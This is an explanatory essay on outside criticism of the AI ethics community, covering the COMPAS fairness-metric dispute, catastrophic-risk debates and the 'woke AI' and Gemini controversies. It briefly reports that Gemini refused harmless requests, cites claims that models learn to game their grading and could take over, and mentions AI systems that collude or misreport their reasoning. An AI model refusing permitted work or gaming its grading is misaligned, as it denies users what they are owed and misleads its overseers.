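# Outside criticism of the AI ethics and fairness community

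## 2016 to 2021: the AI fairness community and the objections to its metrics

The AI ethics community is a loose network of researchers, journalists and advocates who study and campaign against harms that AI systems already cause, above all discrimination. It took shape in the second half of the 2010s. *Machine Bias* (2016), by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, argued that a risk score used in courts was biased against black defendants. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, reported that commercial programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in up to 35 percent of photographs, against under 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. The conference now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) first met that year. Gebru later co-led Google's ethical AI team and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language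 models. She says Google fired her, while Google said she resigned.

Members of the community ask developers to test their systems for differences between groups, to disclose how they built them and to accept outside audits. Some want to ban certain uses, such as face recognition by police.

The outside critics come from statistics, economics, machine-learning engineering, the movement worried about AI catastrophe, and conservative politics. Several of the people who raised the technical objections are only partly outsiders, because they publish on fairness themselves and also want less discrimination. The technical objections concern the community's fairness metrics, the statistics that compare how a model treats different groups or errs on them.

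### Two legal ideas of discrimination

Much of the technical dispute over fairness metrics comes from the difference between two concepts of discrimination in American law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others, whatever the intent.

The Supreme Court established the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out most black employees and had little to do with job performance. The Court held the rule illegal regardless of the company's motive. But as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), the doctrine forbids only unjustified disparities, so the rule would have been lawful if the job had required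 a diploma. The doctrine also rests mostly on statutes in areas such as employment and housing, and legal scholars disagree about whether those statutes are compatible with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

A model that does not use race as an input can still have a disparate impact. Removing that impact by giving each race its own cut-off score conflicts with the rule against disparate treatment.

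### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. As they explain in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they treated every medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as the event predicted. Their counts give these rates:

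| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

The two middle rows caused the scandal. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labeled higher risk, and white defendants who reoffended had received low scores more often than Black defendants who reoffended.

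In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the conclusion outright, arguing that a medium or high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for either race. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp soon also defended the score in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They reanalysed ProPublica's data using the standards that psychologists apply to educational tests, under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. They found no such difference. High-risk defendants were rearrested in 73 percent of cases if white and 75 percent if black. The score ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender about 70 percent of the time in both groups.

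Flores and his co-authors also objected that ProPublica had studied people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had built the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole. They criticized the reporters for combining three risk categories into two, and for treating an interaction effect with a p-value of 0.0578 as meaningful when a sample of over 10,000 called for a stricter test. They said they endorsed neither COMPAS nor the use of risk scores in sentencing. Their larger concern was that bad press for risk scores would stall efforts to reduce the prison population.

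The objection about categories does not explain away the racial gap, because ProPublica found a wider ratio, three to one, when it counted only "high" scores as predictions of reoffending. The criminologists' own table shows a similar gap, with 14 percent of black non-reoffenders scoring high, compared with 5 percent of white ones. ProPublica's other main evidence, a regression, is weaker. It found that black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to receive a higher score when age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending were held constant. But COMPAS uses more than 100 factors, so those the regression left out may explain part of the gap.

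Both camps' figures were correct. A given score from the tool corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending for each race, but among people who did not reoffend, black people were more likely than white people to be wrongly rated high risk.

### Why the metrics conflict

Two papers soon showed that no cleverer tool could have satisfied everyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, took three conditions that people had proposed as fairness:

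1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30 percent, 30 percent have the outcome.
2. Among people who do not have the outcome, the average score is the same in both groups.
3. Among people who do have it, the average score is again the same in both groups.

They proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group has the outcome. Requiring the conditions to hold only approximately helps little, since the data must then come close to one of those two situations. The proof assumes nothing about how anyone arrives at the scores, so it covers a human judge's hunches as well as software.

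Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no labels, by way of an identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The identity follows from these definitions, so it holds for any classifier. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

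In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 20 percent. The model has a positive predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged (so that 60% are correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
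| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in either group, and the model catches the same proportion of reoffenders in each, but people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to group A. To equalise the false positive rates without changing the miss rates, the designer could raise group B's false positive rate to 40 percent, but this would wrongly flag 320 people there instead of 80, and only 27 percent of the group's flags would be correct. Lowering group A's rate to 10 percent would mean catching the same 300 reoffenders with only 50 false positives, which would require far better information about group A than the designer has.

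In Broward County, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates between the two races. The actual gap was 21 percentage points. If one puts ProPublica's counts into the identity and gives both races the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, the difference in base rates alone produces a gap of 15 to 17 points, depending on which race's values one uses.

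Chouldechova showed how the gap could cause harm. She imagined a court that gives everyone labelled high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The average penalties for harmless people in the two groups would then differ by the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. In the example above, if a high-risk label adds a year in prison, harmless people in group A serve on average 3.6 months more than harmless people in group B. She wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept that no statistic can settle.

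### The objection from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel went further and denied that error rates measure fairness at all. They thought the impossibility theorems mostly show a conflict between criteria that are each flawed.

Their argument starts with a hypothetical judge who knows each defendant's true probability of committing a violent crime if released, and detains everyone above 25 percent, regardless of group. Suppose one group has more members somewhat above that threshold, at 40 percent for instance. Six in ten of those people would not have committed a violent crime, and each counts as a false positive. The group therefore has a higher false positive rate because of how risk is distributed among its members, even though the judge applied the same threshold to everyone. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, in which an error rate averages over everyone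 above the threshold, while discrimination depends on where the threshold is set.

Corbett-Davies and Goel used two examples to show that false positive rates can be a misleading measure of fairness. In the first, prosecutors begin charging black residents with minor drug offences, and courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. The false positive rate for black defendants falls because the number of harmless people in jail is unchanged while the pool of harmless defendants has grown. The metric improves even though the policy hurts black residents. In the second, they took the Broward data and made the predictions for black defendants progressively worse by discarding information that separated low risk from high. The false positive rates for the two races became equal only when the black defendants' scores were barely better than chance, so the people detained were no longer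 the most dangerous.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated the harm done by imposing fairness constraints on detention decisions. They built their own risk model from the records of 3,377 Broward defendants and compared rules that each detained 30 percent of them. The safest rule that equalises false positive rates uses a separate risk threshold for each race. Compared with a single threshold for everyone, it led to an estimated 7 percent more violent crime by released defendants, and 14 percent of the people it detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. For the safest rule that equalises detention rates, the figures were 9 percent and 17 percent. Because most victims of violent crime know the offender, leniency towards high-risk black defendants largely endangers other black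 residents, the group the constraints are meant to help.

The same paper also reports a drawback of the single threshold, which detained 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. Among defendants who committed no violent crime afterwards, the rates were 32 percent and 14 percent respectively.

The critics objected just as strongly to two rules that companies tend to prefer, removing the protected trait and calibration. Removing the trait can itself discriminate. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a court that relies on the sex-blind score will jail women who are less likely to reoffend than the men it releases. ProPublica had also noticed this difference. Calibration, the main argument for COMPAS, is easy to abuse. A bank that scores applicants only by postcode can have perfectly calibrated scores and still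 refuse creditworthy black applicants in poor districts, much as redlining did.

The mathematics is sound, and it shows that unequal error rates alone do not prove an algorithm is biased. The 7 percent figure is less certain because it depends on how crime is measured. The data record arrests, and police arrest black and white offenders at different rates for the same conduct, especially for minor drug crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias and concede that it has no easy solution. They put more trust in data on arrests for violent crime, which show that 21 percent of black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were later arrested for such crimes. Using a single threshold also means assuming that a mistaken detention does equal harm regardless of who is detained. They acknowledge that detaining black defendants may do more social harm, which could justify separate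 thresholds.

### The economists' alternative

A group of economists and computer scientists, some of whom had proved the impossibility theorem, proposed separating prediction from decision-making. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argued that a preference for equity should change how a decision-maker uses a prediction, not the prediction itself. In their view, a college that wants more black students should predict everyone's grades as accurately as it can, using race if that helps, and then admit black applicants at a different cut-off. In their admissions data, including race could raise both diversity and the quality of the class, because leaving it out discarded information.

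In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) split the gap between two groups' average predictions into differences in base rates, in how well the data measure the outcome, and in the model's errors, to show where the gap comes from. Better data and modelling can shrink the last two. The base-rate difference comes from society, so remedying it requires changes outside the software.

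They also dispute the slogan "bias in, bias out". Suppose a judge holds black defendants to a stricter standard, releasing only those who are very unlikely to miss a court date. An algorithm trained on released defendants will then learn that black defendants are good risks and recommend releasing more of them. This reversal requires accurate data on the outcome. Court appearances are hard to misrecord, but arrests depend partly on where the police were looking.

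The economists also want the algorithm compared with the person it would replace. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison for bail. The team trained a model on New York City cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. They had to work around the fact that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. In the simulation, crime by released defendants fell by up to about 25 percent with the same number in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to about 42 percent with no more crime. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time. According to the 2017 working paper of the same study, judges tend to treat noise as signal.

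These gains are very large compared with the 7 percent loss from requiring equal false positive rates, and they are the best argument for keeping risk scores despite their unequal errors. But they come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes the decisions. Real judges see the algorithm's advice and frequently override it, and the simulation cannot predict the results when they do.

The economists' position on regulation is closer to the community's than one might expect. Rambachan and colleagues conclude that firms should be free to use any predictive trait, including race, if they disclose their full training data and procedure to the regulator for audit. Without the audit, the case for allowing this is weaker, because some firms may want to discriminate.

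### Biased data and ethics review

The most public quarrels of the period took place on Twitter. In June 2020 users found that a program for sharpening blurred faces turned a pixelated Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed this to a training set of mostly white faces and said that different photographs would have given a different result. Timnit Gebru answered that scholars had repeatedly explained why biased data does not account for all the harms of machine learning; people also choose which systems to build, what to optimise and whom to test them on. LeCun replied at length, later apologised for his manner and stopped posting for a time.

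That December, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, attacked the new ethics review at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The organisers had begun asking authors to discuss the social effects of their work and sending some papers to ethics reviewers. Domingos argued that a scientific conference should not police the ethics of technical papers and that reviewers' politics would decide the outcome. Defenders replied that medicine and psychology have had ethics review for decades, and that declining to ask about harm is also a political choice. Domingos's worry about reviewer bias deserved a more specific answer, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

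### Testing the trade-off

Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan had already tested the factual core of LeCun's position in a 2019 study of American hospitals. They examined an algorithm that picks out patients for extra care and affects millions of people. It was meant to find the sickest patients, but its designers had trained it to predict future medical costs. Hospitals and insurers spend less on black patients than on equally ill white ones, so black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Fixing the disparity would have raised the black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

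More representative data would not have helped here, because the records were plentiful and the predictions of cost were accurate for both races. The fault lay in the choice to predict cost, which supports Gebru's side of the argument. A better target improves both accuracy and equity, because the program finds more of the patients it is meant to find and treats black patients more fairly. The case also supports Corbett-Davies and Goel's warning that a bad label makes any metric computed from it unreliable. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that insurers and hospitals may have wanted to predict cost, in which case the error was a problem for society but not for them.

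In 2021 Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani looked for the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in four areas of public policy: education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. In each area, an agency could help or inspect only a limited number of cases and wanted a model to rank them. The researchers adjusted the cut-offs so that the model found people in need at the same rate in every group, and lost almost no accuracy.

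This does not contradict the Broward result, because the two teams measured different things. Rodolfa and his colleagues equalised the share of needy people whom a programme reaches, while the Broward study equalised the share of harmless people whom a court detains. Helping a person slightly lower on the list wastes little, but releasing a slightly more dangerous defendant can endanger somebody. The method Rodolfa's team used, like the one that worked less well in Florida, also relies on separate cut-offs for separate groups, which may be illegal when the groups are races, however small the loss of accuracy.

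Later work has focused less on whether accuracy and fairness trade off than on where a given system stands. Many models can be equally accurate overall but differ widely in whom they get wrong, so a developer who has never searched among them can often reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. Once those improvements have been made, any further reduction lowers accuracy. The final version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) shows that formal fairness constraints can also be counterproductive. In college admissions, they typically produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have admitted by aiming directly for diversity and preparation.

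Under disparate-impact law, a firm may have to adopt an alternative algorithm that serves its business equally well with a smaller disparity. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas examined how hard a developer must search for one. They found that no purely numerical definition of such an alternative works, in part because a model that looks equally good on old data may do worse on new cases, and that courts will have to rely on a standard of reasonable search. The idea that fairness rules make AI less accurate, which the federal government took up in 2025, is therefore true of only some systems, and the only way to tell which is to test them.

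## 2021 to 2023: the charge of neglecting catastrophic risk

Statisticians and economists had disputed how the AI ethics community measured discrimination. From 2021, other outsiders argued that AI posed a more important danger than discrimination. Many belonged to the overlapping movements of rationalists, who study how to reason well, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers. They feared catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They called the work of preventing such a catastrophe AI safety or AI alignment.

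In July 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post that people should fear what AI already is, above all its effect on jobs, and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Scott Alexander, whose blog many rationalists read, replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that Acemoglu's only argument against the future danger was that a present one exists. Nobody, he wrote, concludes from this year's hurricanes that climate change cannot cause famines by 2100. He also doubted the present danger, because Acemoglu's own research had found no detectable effect of AI on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Electricity, he argued, also put people out of work and made tyrants more efficient. He thought a superintelligent machine would differ from earlier technologies because it would be a new kind of actor whose ethics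 humans only partly control.

Acemoglu was outside the AI ethics community, so refuting his article does not refute the community's case. Alexander also said that his low opinion of research on present harms was personal, and that the two sides were natural allies. Methods for finding out how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might later reveal whether a stronger system is hiding its goals.

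A year later, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) explained the split in Vox. That November, Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist on leave at OpenAI, said in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that the two communities "despise each other". He thought politics worsened the hostility, because the ethics people were almost all on the left and the alignment people were often centrists or libertarians.

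### The four claims

The charge combines four independent claims: that a catastrophe would do far more harm than the problems the ethics community studies, that few people work on preventing one, that the community underestimated what AI would become able to do, and that its vocabulary displaced the older meaning of "safety".

The argument from stakes rests on multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, even without the future generations whom many effective altruists also count. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes an "orthodox" wing of the movement that considers climate change, war and the future of American democracy insignificant compared with AI.

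Critics reject the 1 percent itself. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that such figures are only opinions. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes and no accepted theory from which to derive a figure. The opinions also vary widely. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median chance of 10 percent that humans' inability to control AI would end humanity. In a forecasting tournament the same year, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and forecasters with strong records put it at 0.38 percent. For a population of 8 billion, these figures give 800 million, 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths.

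Even the lowest of these is a very large number. Declining to name a probability does not avoid the decision, since a government that spends nothing is acting as though the risk were negligible or impossible to reduce. But the size of a danger does not show that anyone can reduce it. Aaronson had stayed out of alignment research since about 2006 for this reason. He could grant the danger and still ask what anyone wanted him to do about it, because the field had neither experiments nor a rigorous theory that would show researchers when they were wrong. He changed his mind once they could experiment on models such as GPT-3.

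Effective altruists favour neglected problems because they think one more researcher makes a bigger difference where there are few. Piper noted that fewer AI labs had teams working on alignment than on ethics. Ethics researchers, however, think their own field is the neglected one. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), they see their rivals as better organised and better at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential positions.

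Critics also complained that the community habitually dismissed the capabilities of language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Gebru's disputed paper with Emily Bender and others, described such a model as stitching words together without reference to meaning. Others more bluntly called the models "spicy autocorrect". Aaronson warned against basing a case on mistakes such as GPT-3's answer that a two-legged cheetah would outrun a four-legged zebra, because each new model had correctly answered many of the questions its predecessor got wrong.

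The complaint about vocabulary comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years. He complained that "AI safety" once meant stopping AI from killing everyone but had come to cover inoffensive chatbots and fair bank loans. Interviewed for *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), he guessed that people who study bias had broadened the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that researchers and technology companies had always used a broad definition, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow it.

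Yudkowsky's own side does not fully support his account. A founding research director of that institute recalls in *Alignment and safety part one* that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 and stretched it to include things like self-driving cars that do not crash, to make their field respectable. An alignment researcher, in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, blames a community "bad at defining and using terms". So the meaning did broaden, but safety researchers started this themselves, and Yudkowsky's suspicion of a hostile motive is only a guess.

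### The clash of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out. That same month, Yudkowsky wrote in Time that the danger might require destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike.

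The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 cited *Stochastic Parrots* in its first footnote. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, responded within days. They agreed with a few of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they said companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the world with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power, and they accused the signatories of ignoring this while stoking fear of imaginary minds. They asked for laws that would force companies to disclose how they build their systems and hold them responsible for the results.

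In late May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and this time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that talk of doomsday benefited technology companies and made it harder to regulate existing harms.

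The argument about companies is that warning that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors, and that lawmakers who worry about future machines will consult the executives who build them and leave alone the products already on sale. The executives' conduct gives this argument some support. The mathematician Olle Häggström places himself on the safety side, but in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) he concedes that the heads of the three labs signed the statement and kept racing. But a warning can be true even if it is good for business, and commercial interest is a poor explanation for Hinton, who had left Google that month so that he could speak freely.

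### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres turned from the critics' interests to their ideology. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which all look forward to a future transformed by technology. They traced these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argued that this ancestry and the hope of a machine-made utopia are shared by the people racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, and the people who warn against it. Torres therefore expects the safety camp to join the race as soon as it believes it has solved alignment.

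Häggström thinks this is partly true as sociology, since talk of slowing AI down was close to taboo among safety researchers until about 2022. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology". He also says they quoted Hinton's remark that superintelligence is a more serious threat than bias but left out its ending, in which Hinton said that bias also needs urgent attention. Bristow and colleagues cite other objectors, who say that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe.

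A movement's history can explain why its members noticed a risk or which solutions they prefer, but not whether the risk exists. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against a defined use, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no defined use to test against. This is a serious argument against building AGI, and much of the safety camp would accept it.

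### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

The most practical reply to the charge was that attention is limited. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, published the day after his post on Acemoglu, Alexander granted that this argument could make sense but doubted that readers would accept the same reasoning about other pairs of problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, a cause of harm today, or a benefit, and then answered questions about their concerns. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but no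 less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants worried more about these present harms than about extinction.

Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. Häggström cites an experiment by Friedrich (2023), in which people who first read about AI safety were more supportive of tackling AI ethics problems. He also cites Grunewald (2023), who found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially after the open letters, though ChatGPT had made every question about AI more newsworthy that year.

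These results are strong evidence against the claim that doomsday talk makes the public care less about discrimination. They provide much less evidence about funding and legislation, where ethics researchers had felt the competition most. Survey respondents can worry more about one problem without worrying less about another, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. Testing whether doomsday talk diverts those resources would require tracking grants, hearings and bills.

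### Two literatures

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers collaborate. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one camp. Five percent of the papers supplied more than 85 percent of the links between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the data, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7 percent.

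The counts also bear on the claim that few people work on safety. The sample has nearly equal numbers of papers with only safety keywords (2,874) and only ethics keywords (2,959). But the study counts ordinary engineering problems as safety, such as models that fail on unfamiliar data, so the number of papers about catastrophe must be smaller. The camps are also less separate than the headline figure suggests, because 51 percent of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists. People tend to write with colleagues who share their training, so a lack of joint papers doesn't prove hostility, let alone that one side is taking the other's money or its influence over legislation.

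Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, with 1,780 papers on safety. The ethics papers contained almost nothing on AI systems that improve themselves, collude with each other or misreport their own reasoning. The charge of neglect is therefore accurate as a description of what the community publishes. The safety papers were open to a similar charge, since they hardly covered software that manages workers or how people can contest automated decisions.

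The same comparison found problems that both groups study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the groups work on these together and state their remaining disagreements openly. Safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts over the years, though this may be partly because authors use the same AI writing tools.

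### The capability claim in late 2026

The critics were right about capability. A model's time horizon, as measured by the evaluator METR, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. People who expected language models to remain a kind of autocomplete were badly wrong. Much of *Stochastic Parrots* holds up despite this mistake, because its warnings about biased training data and synthetic text matter more when models are good enough for everyone to use.

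The case for catastrophe that Häggström sets out requires a machine that is far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize power and has goals that conflict with human welfare. METR's measurements support the first condition but are not evidence about the second. Some critics of the safety camp have kept their position on other grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions take decades to absorb even a very capable technology, which leaves time to correct mistakes. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna still treat prophecies of doom and of utopia as two forms of the same hype.

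Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks there is far less time. In November 2026, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*, he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such probabilities applies to this forecast too, but Christiano gives a mechanism that researchers can study now. Developers reward models for high scores instead of for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness had a related fault.

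## 2022 to 2024: the "woke AI" campaign and the Gemini images

People who feared an AI catastrophe thought the ethics community was working on the wrong problem, while conservatives thought its work was doing damage. Conservatives used the label "woke AI" for systems they thought put progressive politics ahead of accuracy. Their first target was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

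Within a week, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, had given the chatbot several online political quizzes, and UnHerd (2022) was discussing his results by 7 December. On 16 December Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in a post quoted by Dazed that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly.

Conservative journalists ran their own tests of ChatGPT. In National Review's *ChatGPT Goes Woke*, Nate Hochman reported that it would not write a story in which Donald Trump beat Joe Biden in 2020, but readily wrote one in which Hillary Clinton beat Trump. It also refused to write a story about Trump losing through voter fraud, but wrote one about Stacey Abrams losing the 2018 Georgia governor's race through voter suppression. According to Fortune (2023), users found that it would write a poem praising Biden but not one praising Trump. A Free Beacon reporter got it to answer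 that it would let a nuclear bomb kill millions rather than utter a racial slur that would defuse the bomb. Hot Air's *MSNBC denies ChatGPT's wokeness* (2023) relayed the exchange.

Single prompts are weak evidence because a chatbot may answer the same question differently an hour later. The Clinton story also has an innocent explanation, since nobody was claiming that she had really won. That explanation doesn't apply to the Abrams story, because some of her supporters did believe she had won.

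In a second piece for National Review (2023), Hochman made a broader argument: because no AI system can be neutral about values, the public should debate which values go in, instead of leaving the choice to a few companies and their advisers. A writer at Vice had explained that ethical-AI researchers block some outputs as part of their job, to prevent harm to minorities. Hochman replied that calling an output harmful was a political judgment. ChatGPT stated without qualification that transgender women are women, while 60 percent of Americans told the pollster Pew that sex at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman. A poll cannot settle what a chatbot should say, but who should decide is a fair question, and ethics researchers ask it themselves about courts and hospitals.

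Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, criticized both of the camps that had spent 2023 fighting each other. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 described a sixty-year campaign of demoralization against technology, conducted under names that included "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "existential risk". He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He asserts this more than he argues for it. Some of the work he dismisses also speeds up the benefits he wants. For example, care would have gone to sicker patients if the hospital algorithm that predicted costs had been corrected.

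### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its chatbot, soon renamed Gemini, at the start of February 2024. On the evening of Tuesday 20 February, complaints about its pictures of people began to spread widely. Users had asked for popes, Vikings, American founding fathers and German soldiers of the Nazi era, and received pictures of women and people of colour. Gemini had also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On Wednesday a Google product manager acknowledged inaccuracies in historical pictures and promised to fix them. On Thursday the company stopped Gemini from generating images of people, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

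On Friday, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

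By then users were testing Gemini's written answers. When it was asked whether Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done society more harm, its answer did not pick either. On 27 February Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", and promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more testing. Albergotti (2024) published the whole memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*.

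### How a fix for stereotypes went wrong

An image model learns from captioned pictures. The prompt "a judge" doesn't specify the judge's sex, age or race, so the model fills them in based on the pictures associated with that word in its training data. The results are often more skewed than real life. In 2023, Bloomberg's reporters generated thousands of pictures with Stable Diffusion, a freely available model, and found women in about 3 percent of its pictures of judges, although 34 percent of American judges are women. Part of the exaggeration comes from a setting that makes pictures match their prompts more closely, because the closest match to "judge" is the most typical judge.

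Developers can correct this by changing the training pictures, tuning the finished model, or altering the request before the image model receives it. OpenAI introduced such a correction for DALL-E 2 in July 2022, for prompts that mentioned a person without giving race or sex. Users soon worked out that it was adding words to their prompts, because when they asked for a person holding a sign, words they hadn't typed, such as "black" or "female", sometimes appeared on the sign.

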